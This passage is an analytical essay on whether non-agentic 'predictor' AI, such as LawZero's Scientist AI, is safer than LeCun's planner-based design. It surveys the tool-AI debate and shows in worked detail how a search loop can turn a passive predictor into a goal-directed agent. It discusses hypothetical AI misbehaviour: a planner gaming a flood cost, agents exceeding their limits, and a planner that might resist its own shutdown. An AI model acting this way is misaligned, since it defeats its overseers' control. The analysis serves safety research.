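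That diagnosis seems to conflict with his February claim that language models are dangerous because they have no objectives. If the agents did exactly what people asked, they had an objective in some sense, and the limits failed. LeCun could answer that the agents had a task but no built-in guardrails, and that a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software) is a poor substitute. The incidents would then support his case for guardrails, but they would also show that obedience to a goal gives little protection when the limits are incomplete.

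### What a system loses without a planner

A world model without a planner can evaluate a proposal but cannot generate one. In LeCun's chemistry example, a predictive model can estimate a compound's properties. Someone who wants a catalyst that separates hydrogen from oxygen has the reverse problem, because they know the property and need to find the compound. LeCun would solve it by optimisation, using the predictive model to guide the search.

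The number of possibilities soon becomes too large to search by hand. If a dam operator can choose among three gate settings on each of forty days, there are 3⁴⁰ possible schedules, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A forecaster could assess any one of them, but the operator would have to decide which ones to ask about, and a program written to do this would be a planner.

Speed is also a problem in the markets AMI Labs has chosen, which include industrial process control, automation, robotics, wearable devices and health care. A controller in a chemical plant may have to adjust a valve every second, and no engineer can read a forecast and respond that often. A doctor being advised has time to weigh a prediction before acting, so a predictor on its own would suit some of AMI Labs' health-care work much better than its robotics.

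LeCun's supporters can also argue that leaving out the planner makes decisions less reliable. A person who reads a forecast may check the consequence they were worried about and overlook others. A planner checks every plan against every criterion on its list, and engineers can review the list afterwards. This advantage depends on how complete the list is, and a person reading the forecast may notice a danger that nobody thought to include.

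Even without a planner, someone has to define harm. Scientist AI's Guardrail needs that definition and a threshold for withholding answers, and LawZero's safety argument depends on the definition being adequate. The users who act on the answers also need sound goals. Bengio's design leaves part of this problem to the people around the machine, which is an improvement only if they handle it better than a cost module would.

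### Whether the costs capture what matters

The main objection is that LeCun's guarantee covers only the costs that designers wrote down. The forum post *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the architecture could lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module.

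In the cost module, hunger and pain are fairly easy to turn into numbers because a robot can measure its battery charge or the force of a collision, but no such sensor exists for "Do not harm people." According to Dawid and LeCun, culture, norms and other people influence the system through changes in the critic, which is a trained network. Much of what people would want from a guardrail may therefore depend on learning, and the design alone would not guarantee that the learned part is safe.

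The cost module also works from predicted states, and LeCun designed the world model to leave out detail it cannot predict. Suppose its summary of a river records the water's height and speed but not the people fishing from the bank. No formula based on that summary can account for danger to them. A designer could train the model to represent people, but the guardrail would then depend on how well that training worked.

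A planner can also reduce a correctly computed cost to zero without achieving what its designer wanted. If the cost module measures flooding at a single gauge, the planner could eliminate the cost by sending the water around the gauge and through a village. A planner can likewise choose a plan whose predicted cost is low only because the world model is wrong about what the plan would do.

Search makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose one in every million plans is harmful but passes the guardrail. An engineer who thought up ten plans a day would come across one about every 270 years. A planner that compared ten million plans for each decision would find about ten every time, and would choose one of them if skipping a precaution made it score better than the safe plans. Both designs need a good definition of harm, but flaws in that definition matter far more in LeCun's.

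The best available reply is that engineers can find and correct these flaws. The planner predicts the result of a plan before acting, so engineers can inspect its proposals in simulation, see that the water goes through the village, and add a penalty for that. They can limit a new system to a narrow range of actions and widen the range as it passes tests. LeCun also expects to have time for this. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he said of AMI Labs' intended applications, "It's not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

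This reply is convincing for a dam or a factory, where the controller has few possible actions and engineers can list most of the states they want to avoid. It is weaker for the systems that LeCun hopes will follow, which he said at VivaTech might reach "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the rules. Unlike an aircraft, a capable planner searches through possible actions, and it might find gaps in its safety tests faster than engineers could close them. Some of the resulting harm could be irreversible.

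### What LeCun says about a world model on its own

LeCun does see uses for a world model without a planner. He and Manyika discuss a scientist who runs a virtual experiment by giving the model a state and a series of interventions, then checks the predicted result in the laboratory. LeCun also describes neural networks that simulate small cubes of the universe, which researchers could combine into a larger simulation to test theories of dark matter. These uses are close to the scientific ones Bengio has in mind. They fit LeCun's claim that nothing is useful without an objective only if the scientist's objective counts. But LeCun calls reasoning and planning "more important" than virtual experiments.

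His reply to Bengio is mainly about usefulness and control. He does not claim that a model trained only to predict would develop goals, or say whether keeping such a model away from a planner would reduce the danger. In its statement of aims, AMI Labs does not mention offering predictions alone as a safety measure.

LeCun's own design can nevertheless be safe by construction only if the world model has no goals, even implicit ones. The planner evaluates plans using only the model's predictions. If training had given the model a tendency to favour some outcome, its predictions could make plans that lead to that outcome score well, and the planner would choose them while still following all its objectives. LawZero's theorem is meant to rule out such implicit agency in the Predictor.

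## The case that non-agency is only a deployment choice

Another objection to Bengio's design is that leaving out the planner does little to keep a system non-agentic, because whoever runs a good predictor can add a planner later and will usually have a reason to. Several writers developed this argument in a debate over "tool AI" that began a decade before LeCun published his design.

### Karnofsky's proposal

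Karnofsky (2012) proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity raising money to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that people could live with. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone released such an AI to act on its goals, even after a hundred experts had checked the design. He preferred tool AI, software that works out what to do and leaves people to carry it out.

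His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice, and misleading her would not improve any of the program's scores.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can always choose the display, and Karnofsky observed that nearly all software of the time allowed this. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system must consider and score actions before taking one, which would keep the two steps separable in more powerful systems.

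But an owner who can separate the steps can also turn the tool into an agent by replacing the second one. Karnofsky answered the objection that developers racing for power would do this by arguing that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theory of safe goals, and that the right defence was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. So the safety of tool AI depended from the beginning on controlling who runs the software.

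Karnofsky's tool is closer to an agent than Bengio's Predictor is, because the tool already searches for the best action and lacks only the step of carrying it out. The Predictor scores whatever statement someone gives it, so turning it into an agent would also require adding the search.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that tool AI might be the right design but was neither obvious nor easy. A general version of Google Maps would have to understand what its user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain the plan. Karnofsky had assumed all four abilities in his short description.

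Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show that predicting well is not enough to plan well. Anyone can calculate exactly what a series of turns will do to the cube. Yet researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, but it is also evidence against the idea that turning a predictor into an agent is trivial.

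A good plan can be hard to explain because the reasons for it may be too long or too technical for anyone to check. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If designers respond by scoring explanations on how users react, they create a second optimiser that works on the users. A participant in the debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

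LawZero's ban on training from consequences addresses this case, because under the ban nothing selects the Predictor's answers for their effect on the reader. The problem would return if an operator added a program to choose which answers to display and tuned that program on users' reactions.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software normally waits for approval. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. People overlook the many programs like these and notice the ones that wait for approval. He thought human advice was often too slow, or added too little, to be worth seeking.

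### Gwern's arguments from money and intelligence

The essayist Gwern Branwen developed this point about cost in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will outcompete tools in both usefulness and intelligence. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure toward agency comes from the people who use and sell the systems.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If human approval takes a fraction h of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. For example, a trading system whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never run more than twice as fast. Requiring human approval sacrifices more speed as the model improves. Suppose a forecast takes nine minutes and a person spends one minute checking it. If a better model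 cuts the forecast to one second, the check's share of the total time rises from 10% to 98%.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where human players work with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also gives YouTube as an example of a company making the conversion, since it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning.

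The argument from intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to examine. Suppose engineers want to know, to the nearest unit, the smallest release between 0 and 1,000 units that floods a campsite. If they rely on records of releases made for other reasons, they may need about a thousand records to have one close enough to the threshold. If they choose each test, they can try 500, then 250 or 750, and find the answer in about ten tests. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, written before the 2012 debate, Yudkowsky made the related argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

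Gwern adds a proof, which he calls trivial, that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can behave exactly like a tool whenever acting would not help. The proof holds for the best possible agent, but training may not find it, and Gwern acknowledges that the agent would need enough data to learn when to refrain from acting. Performance in the proof also means only success at the task, so a system that did the task slightly better but occasionally caused a disaster would count as an improvement.

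The argument from intelligence also relies on a very broad idea of agency. Gwern includes a network's choice of which parts of an image to study and a training program's choice of which examples to use next. Neither choice has to favour one outcome in the outside world over another, so a predictor could make both and remain non-agentic, because it would not be goal-directed in LawZero's sense. Experiments in the world are different, but people can run them and add the results to the training data. That would be slower, especially for problems with few existing records. LeCun estimates that prediction supplies far more information per sample than reward does, which suggests that passive training can provide much of a model's general knowledge of the world.

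### The argument as four claims

Taken together, these writers give an argument with four steps:

1. A model that predicts the world well can also predict what would follow from an action.
2. Ranking a list of actions by their predicted results takes very little code.
3. A system that ranks actions and carries them out is more useful to its owner than one that only predicts.
4. Some owner will therefore build one.

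Bengio accepts the technical claims about prediction and ranking. He and his colleagues want the Predictor to forecast agents, actions and their consequences. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described getting a policy from the Predictor by ranking actions by the probability that each would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

A policy that used only this score would trade safety for success. Suppose one plan succeeds 95% of the time and breaks a safety rule in 10% of cases, while a more careful plan succeeds 80% of the time and almost never breaks one. If success and safety are independent, the first plan scores about 0.86 and the second about 0.80, so the policy picks the first. A designer would need to add a separate limit on risk. Bengio said he was working on a modified training method that would give such an agent the same kind of guarantees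 as the Predictor, but LawZero's published theorem does not cover such an agent.

The claim about ranking is easy to overstate because it assumes that someone already has a list of actions worth ranking. Listing a few gate settings is easy, but for a forty-day schedule or a plan to win a market, finding good candidates is much of the work. Researchers can measure how much work it takes.

Whether systems that act are more useful depends partly on how quickly a task requires decisions, but the market as a whole seems to favour agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are making their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Bengio told Wiblin that the world "is demanding and building" agents.

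The last claim is about incentives and access, and it depends heavily on how many organisations have a copy of the predictor. Suppose each one has a 2% chance per year of turning it into a dangerous agent, independently of the others. With fifty organisations, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show why "somebody will build it" is much more convincing for a model that anyone can download than for one that a single laboratory keeps under guard.

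### A chess classifier and a cure for cancer

After Bengio and colleagues published their proposal in 2025, critics on the forum LessWrong used the older argument against it. The paper contrasts a goal-directed chess program with a neutral classifier. One critic pointed out that it would be easy to train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. Someone who plays the top-graded move every turn then has a chess player, even though the only change is that people treat the classifier's outputs as moves.

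The example shows that we can learn little about a system from a harmless description of the model inside it. It does not show that the goal of winning comes from the classifier, because a parent who wanted to lose to a child could use the same grades to pick a poor move each turn. The goal comes from the rule for choosing among the grades. The classifier does have some purpose built in, because "quality" here means quality for winning. The Predictor would lack even that, since it can estimate the probability of any outcome a user names.

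Another participant argued that acting on a predictor's answers does not make the predictor equivalent to an agent, because a powerful agent is dangerous when its outputs are selected for their effects, even effects that people try to prevent. Suppose a dam operator announces that he will open the sluice whenever the forecast chance of a flood exceeds 20%. A predictor trained for accuracy will still report 21% if that is its estimate, whereas training that rewarded a full reservoir would favour a report of 19% to keep the sluice closed. This comparison leaves out forecasts that change the event they describe, which are also a problem for a predictor trained for accuracy.

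The same participant placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end, developers reward a system for a company's stock price after years of rapid actions. At the other, training scores each output directly and ignores its effects. Today's reinforcement learning for language models falls in between, with shorter tasks and less connection to the outside world than the stock price example. The stock price method would almost certainly produce a powerful agent if the system became competent, while scoring outputs directly would be much less likely to. An owner might still be able to build an agent from a model trained on direct scores but could choose not to, whereas an owner wouldn't have that choice if training had already given the system goals.

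The critic accepted the spectrum but doubted that people could easily make the choice. An engineering team that always loads the predictor's suggested code into a robot lets the predictor's answers regularly affect the world, perhaps without having decided to build an agent. The critic also raised a problem with comparing the methods at equal ability. If agency helps a system learn, a non-agentic method may need a larger training run to reach the same level, and the larger run may itself make the system more agentic. Nobody has calculated the net effect, and finding it may take experiments.

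A different critic asked how the system would answer "How can cancer be cured?" The answer might be a list of steps that includes building an agent to do the research. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* made a more general version of this argument years earlier. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan can use money, staff, energy and the tool itself to carry it out. If the tool is very capable, it may be the most valuable of these resources, so the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A plan could have the same effect less openly if it had people consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

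This objection applies more directly to Karnofsky's tool than to the Predictor, which does not write plans. But a user could give the Predictor two plans and ask how likely each is to produce a cure within ten years. Suppose it gives 5% for a programme of ordinary trials and 30% for an autonomous research agent with its own laboratory. Both could be its best estimates, and a user who looked only at those numbers would build the agent. Telling the system to answer and then stop would not help, because that instruction does not restrict what the system recommends.

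An honest predictor offers some protection here, because the user can also ask it how likely the agent is to cause a catastrophe. A tool that hid the danger to get its plan accepted would be much worse. LawZero's Guardrail is meant to check for harm automatically, but someone who runs the Predictor without it has to remember to ask about harm, and has to care about the answer.

### Drexler's bounded services

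In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler takes a position between tool AI and general agents. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task. At a dam, one service might forecast rainfall, another propose release schedules, and a third check those schedules against safety limits. A controller could then move the gate within a fixed range. Some of these services plan or act, but none has an open-ended goal such as maximising the dam's profits for the next thirty years.

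Drexler disagrees with Gwern mainly about usefulness. Gwern summarises him as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency and the spread of reinforcement learning. On this view, a business mostly wants particular jobs done, and it can automate them without handing its affairs to one general agent. Taking a person out of a fast control loop removes the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law describes, even if the controller that replaces them can only move one gate.

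Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment on his work, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". Someone could also turn his services into an agent by connecting the forecaster, the scheduler and the controller under a program with a broad goal, without changing any of them.

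His economic forecast looks weaker now that the leading laboratories compete to sell general agents. But bounded tasks are still useful without that forecast, because they give owners an alternative to approving every action by hand. Owners can let a system act on its own within narrow limits on time, money and access. This keeps much of the speed that Gwern thinks competition will require, but owners have to maintain the limits as they connect more services.

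### What a reversible property is worth

The argument from Karnofsky to the LessWrong critics establishes that non-agency is reversible. Someone with the weights, or with unrestricted queries and some code of their own, can build a goal-directed system from a model that has no goals. Gwern goes further and predicts that people will move from tool AIs to agents, calling the use of tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

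A reversible safety property can still be valuable. Anyone with ammunition can load an unloaded gun, but storing guns unloaded prevents many accidents. Bengio similarly distinguishes accident from intent. He told Wiblin that his guarantee concerns harm an AI would do "of its own accord", and that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a technical way to avoid losing control.

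An operator who adds a goal by attaching a planner to a predictor can also read the goal, change it, or delete the planning code to recover the original model. If the goal had arisen in training, the operator might not know what it is, and disconnecting the tools would leave it in the weights. This advantage lasts only while the operator controls the machine. A planner with a good enough predictor could find that preventing its own shutdown helps meet its goal, and a goal written in plain code would then be as hard to remove as one that arose in training.

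The likelihood that somebody will build an agent is not an objection specific to Scientist AI. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that people who knew how to build a well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one. If that possibility ruled out a line of safety research, it would rule out almost all of them.

It matters more how much a predictor would add to what someone who wants to build agents already has. Several companies already sell general agents, so a predictor no better than the models inside them would add little. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models because its training aims at what is true. If he is right, the improvement that made its forecasts more useful would also make people more tempted to convert it into an agent. If they held off for years and then converted it,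 the capability of agents could increase sharply all at once.

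## How much work it takes to attach a planner

The cost module that a planner needs can be one line of code. The search program is a standard algorithm that often needs no training data, although it may need thousands of predictions for every decision. When robotics researchers have added planners to passive video models, most of the extra training has taught the model what actions do. The Predictor takes its questions in words, so it may not need that training.

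### Tree search

Tree search suits problems with a short list of options at each step. Trying them all at every step would take too long, so modern versions concentrate on the branches that look best so far. In each round, the program starts from the current situation and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. A network estimates how good that position is, and the program uses the estimate to update the average score of each move that led there. After many rounds, it plays the move it has explored most.

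At each branching point, the program follows the option with the highest value of

V + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

V is the option's average score so far, and P is the probability assigned to it in advance by a trained network. The program has tried this option n times and all the options at this point N times in total. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose a dam controller has made 16 tries. It held the water in 13 of them, with an average score of 0.60, and opened the gate in three, with an average of 0.55. The network gave holding a probability of 0.7 and opening 0.3, and c is 1. Holding then scores 0.60 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.80, and opening scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.85. The controller tries opening the gate again, even though holding has the better average, because it has tried opening only three times.

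AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, shows how much search can improve a network's play without changing its weights. When the network simply played the move it rated most probable, it had an Elo rating of 3,055. With tree search, the same network reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength, a gap of 2,130 points means the version without search would win about one game in 210,000. The search needed no training data of its own, but the program had to run the network many times for each move instead of once.

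AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it had a perfect world model from the start. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned its own model. For any sequence of actions, its network predicted the reward, the promising next moves and the likely final result, and tree search used those predictions to choose moves. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it achieved the best average results of its time on 57 Atari games.

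However, both systems learned from games they had played using search, so their networks were never passive predictors. The systems show how much search can add at run time, but not how hard it is to add search to a model trained only to predict.

### Sampling and refitting

A robot arm can move by any distance in any direction, so a planner cannot list its options. Many robotics researchers use the cross-entropy method instead. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) describes it for a robot that has a camera, touch sensors and a picture of the result its operator wants:

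1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a bell curve.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Measure how far each predicted result is from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and shift and narrow the bell curve to fit them.
5. Repeat several times, then carry out the best sequence.

This can work quickly. In the reservoir example, a release of a units has a penalty of (20 − a)² + a², and the best release is 10. Suppose the first batch contains releases of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 units. The best two are 9 and 12, with penalties of 202 and 208, so the next bell curve has its centre at 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If that curve produces 8.6, 9.7, 10.4 and 12.1, the best two are 9.7 and 10.4. Their average is 10.05, which is very close to 10 after nine predictions in total.

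The cross-entropy method needs only a score for each prediction, so anyone who can send the world model enough queries can use it. LeCun's slope-based planner has to calculate how a change in the action passes through the model, which usually requires access to the weights.

### V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former group at Meta, is a good test of how much work it takes to add a planner to a passive model. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) began with more than a million hours of internet video and no record of any actions. Their encoder converts video into an abstract numerical summary. During training, they hid parts of each clip and adjusted the network to predict the summary of the missing parts. The resulting model could fill gaps in a video, but it had no input for an action.

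The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. This network predicts the summary of the next frame from the summary of the current frame, the position of the robot's gripper and a proposed movement. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the researchers used no labels to mark which was which or what the operator was trying to do. Even at this stage, the model learned the effects of movements without being given a goal.

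| | Video encoder | Added action predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours |
| Parameters | About 1 billion | About 300 million |
| Training steps | 252,000 | 94,500 |
| Clips per step | 3,072 | 256 |
| Clips processed (steps × clips per step) | About 774 million | About 24 million |

The added network needed less than one sixteen-thousandth as many hours of video as the original model. The difference in computing was much smaller because training repeatedly reused the same robot recordings. The added network processed about one clip for every 32 in the original training. It also has nearly a third as many parameters as the encoder, so it was a substantial network, though still small compared with the model it extended.

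The goal and the planner required no training. An operator supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner scores each action by how close the model's predicted summary is to the summary of that photograph. Each action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. In each of ten rounds, the planner samples 800 actions, keeps the best ten and refits the bell curve to them. That makes 8,000 predictions for each movement, which took 16 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. After each movement, the system takes a new picture and plans again.

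Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that learned by imitating robot operators, succeeded in 15% and 10%, even though its developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings before Assran and colleagues trained it further. The percentages are rough because they ran only ten trials per task in each laboratory. For example, the system succeeded in 65% of trials when it only had to grasp the cup, but in 80% when it also had to put the cup in the right place.

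The planner looked only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished task. The system made four movements toward the first, ten toward the second and four toward the third. So people had worked out the order of the steps, and the planner only had to find the movements for each one.

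The same search can be much less useful with a different world model. Assran and colleagues also attached it to Cosmos, a video generator that Nvidia had trained on 20 million hours of video, after adapting Cosmos to the same robot data. With Cosmos, the search took four minutes to choose each movement while considering a tenth as many samples as with V-JEPA 2, so each prediction was about 150 times slower. The robot reached the target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compact summary instead of a full picture, and its predictions were fast enough for a more thorough search.

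### Training a policy on imagined futures

Developers can train a policy inside the world model instead of having the system search before every action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft this way.

Each practice episode starts from a recorded moment of play. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the cycle repeats to produce an imagined stretch of play. One small network estimates whether the policy has completed its task, and another estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the chosen action more likely if the total reward R is higher than v, the second network's prediction for that situation, and less likely if R is lower. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of R − v. A further training term keeps the policy close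 to how people played.

Like the compiled policies in LeCun's design, the finished policy acts without a search. This makes it fast enough for a game that runs at 20 frames per second, but harder to redirect than a planner.

The researchers trained the world model on 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid contractors. They trained the added parts on the same recordings and on rewards for 20 tasks, which they derived from the game's log of events such as a player mining iron. They first trained the whole model to imitate the players' actions and recognise completed tasks. They then froze its main network, which has 1.6 billion parameters, and updated only the small networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. Training these small networks took more computation than their size suggests, because the main network still had to generate every imagined frame.

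The final test was to find a diamond within an hour of play, starting from an empty inventory. A practised human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts and was the first agent to find a diamond after learning only from recordings. People also helped with the planning by giving the agent a fixed sequence of 25 sub-tasks, starting with chopping wood.

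A policy that learned from scratch by imitating the players made an iron pickaxe, an easier milestone, in 0.6% of attempts. A policy that imitated them but started from the world model succeeded in 16.9%, and practice in imagined play raised this to 29.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from starting with a model that had learned to predict, before any training by reward. But only the agent that had practised in imagined play ever found a diamond.

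Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the world model needed. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the keyboard and mouse actions for only some of those hours. They scored the model's predictions on a scale where 0% matches a model trained with no action records and 100% matches one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of action records, the model scored 85% on pixel accuracy and 100% on structural similarity, a measure of whether images have the same shapes and patterns. With ten hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

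The model also applied what it had learned about actions to new places. In one experiment, the researchers supplied action records only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. They then tested the model in two other dimensions of the game, which look very different and which it had seen only in videos without action records. It scored 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on structural similarity.

These tests measured the model's predictions, not how well an agent played. The agent that found diamonds used a world model with action records for all 2,541 hours, so the results do not establish that 100 hours of records would produce an equally good agent. They do suggest that a model can learn most of its information about a world from video alone, and that a fairly small amount of data with action records can then teach it the effects of its actions.

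*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that covers Dreamer 4, compares this recipe to how developers train language models. In both cases, they train a large predictor on varied data, then use reward to train a policy on text or video that the model generates. In a language model, the predictor and the policy are the same network. Dreamer 4 separates them more, because the part that predicts the next frame is designed to receive no information about the current task. Its predictions depend on the policy's actions, but not directly on the goal behind them.

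### Robot planning in 2026

Several robotics papers from 2026 keep the main parts of V-JEPA 2's method and change one or two others, which helps show what is still difficult.

A better world model can make the planner much more successful. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a system whose world model represents a scene as separate objects. It completed 86.1% of a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. Replacing only the predictor in V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success rate to 58.3%. If these results hold more widely, someone with a working planner could make it much more capable by connecting it to a newer model.

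In other cases, the search is the weak point. *BridgeV2W* (2026) applies V-JEPA 2's planning method to a video generator. The method worked well for picking up and placing objects but poorly on tasks that required a lot of rotation, and an analysis attributed the failures more to the search than to the world model. When the gripper has to turn around several axes while holding an object, small changes to a good plan often ruin it, so the best samples are a poor guide to where to search next. But *Slot-JEPA* reports 83.3% success on its rotation task, compared with 20.0% for V-JEPA 2.1. The two papers used different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but the result suggests that a better description of the scene can also make the search easier.

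A robot hand has many more joints than a simple gripper, so *DexLatentWorld* (2026) translates the movements of different hands into a shared code of 32 numbers. A five-step plan then has 160 numbers, far too many to try every combination. The planner starts from a bell curve fitted to recorded movements, so its first samples already resemble real hand movements. The same method also controlled a gripper without further training.

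Some planners choose among actions that existing policies propose instead of searching for their own. In *CLAP* (2026), several policies each propose an action, a video model predicts the results, and the robot carries out the proposal with the best predicted reward. The researchers had trained the video model only on one-armed robots, but after they adapted it with a few examples, its predictions were accurate enough to plan for a two-armed robot. A good predictor is therefore valuable to companies that already have agents, because they can use it to choose among their agents' proposals without building a planner from scratch.

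Getting data on actions still takes work in robotics. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder frozen, as Assran and colleagues did, but replaces their 62 hours of robot data with a large mixture of robot demonstrations. The smaller dataset was enough for a convincing proof of concept, but developers who want reliable control may need much more.

### Turning the Predictor into a policy

V-JEPA 2 needed robot data because its original training contained no information about which movement a command would produce. The Predictor can take a description of an action as part of the context x. This is most convenient for actions that people already express in words or code, such as sending an email, placing an order, running a program or giving instructions to staff. A robot would still need something to translate "close the gripper gently" into motor commands.

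Let G be the statement that the goal is met and H the statement that a specified harm occurs. For each available action a, a short program asks the Predictor for

S(a) = Q(G and not H | x, someone takes action a),

and then chooses the action with the highest S(a). The context has to present a as something that a person brings about, not as something that people merely observe.

Suppose a dam operator wants the reservoir to hold at least 50 units of water on 1 August, and the harm is a flood anywhere downstream. The Predictor might give the following probabilities, which are invented:

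| Action today | Goal met | Flood | Goal met and no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Release 5 units | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Release 10 units | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Release 20 units | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The program releases 5 units. If the operator deletes the words "and not H" from the query, the program releases nothing, which leaves a 30% chance of a flood. If the operator instead keeps those words and adds a rule that the chance of a flood must stay below 5%, the program releases 10 units. The Predictor gives the same answers about the world in each case, and the operator changes the policy by editing a line of text.

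The procedure takes four queries and a loop of a few lines. The Guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe already includes the question about harm, so someone converting the system would only need to add a question about the goal and a rule that picks the best answer.

LawZero has not yet built a full-scale Predictor, so nobody has tested this conversion on one. The robotics results make it likely that the method would work for short tasks if the Predictor accurately predicted the effects of actions. They are weaker evidence about business or politics, where the effects of an action take months to appear and depend on how other people respond.

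### Longer plans

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of steps in a plan. With five options at each of three steps, there are 5³ = 125 possible plans, and the program can query the Predictor about all of them. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ plans, which would take 231 days to check at 500 predictions a second, the speed of V-JEPA 2's planner. The Predictor would probably be slower, particularly when it averages over several explanations that the Explainer generates.

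Sampling greatly reduces this number if the operator will accept a good plan instead of the best one. The chance that N randomly chosen plans include none of the best fraction f is (1 − f)ᴺ. N has to be about 4,600 for a 99% chance of finding a plan in the best 0.1%, however many plans there are.

The cross-entropy method can improve on random sampling by using the best plans in each batch to guide the next. It first gives each of the ten options at every step a probability of 0.1. Suppose the program draws 1,000 plans, keeps the best 50, and finds that 30 of them release 5 units on the first day. In the next batch, it gives that option a probability of 0.6 on the first day and sets the other probabilities in the same way. Ten batches require 10,000 queries, a millionth of the full number, and would take 20 seconds at the same speed.

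This kind of search works only if plans that come close to success score better than plans that don't. A dam schedule that misses its target by one unit is usually better than one that misses by 20, so the search can improve step by step. A combination lock with ten dials has 10¹⁰ settings, and if every wrong setting scores the same, the search can't use failed attempts to find better ones. Many real tasks fall between these two cases.

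The Predictor would allow another shortcut that V-JEPA 2 lacks. A model that predicts one frame at a time must predict every intermediate state, but the Predictor can predict August directly. The program could query the probability of reaching the goal "if the operator releases 5 units today and experienced staff run the dam afterwards". It would then need only ten queries to choose the first step and 100 to choose all ten steps. The Predictor would have to predict accurately what the staff would do later, which may be harder than predicting the water level.

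Another system could also suggest the plans, as the robot policies do in *CLAP*. An ordinary language model could write 20 plans, and the Predictor could rank them in 20 queries. The Explainer might also supply plans, because if the query concerned a future in which the goal had been met, some of the statements it proposed could describe how people had met the goal.

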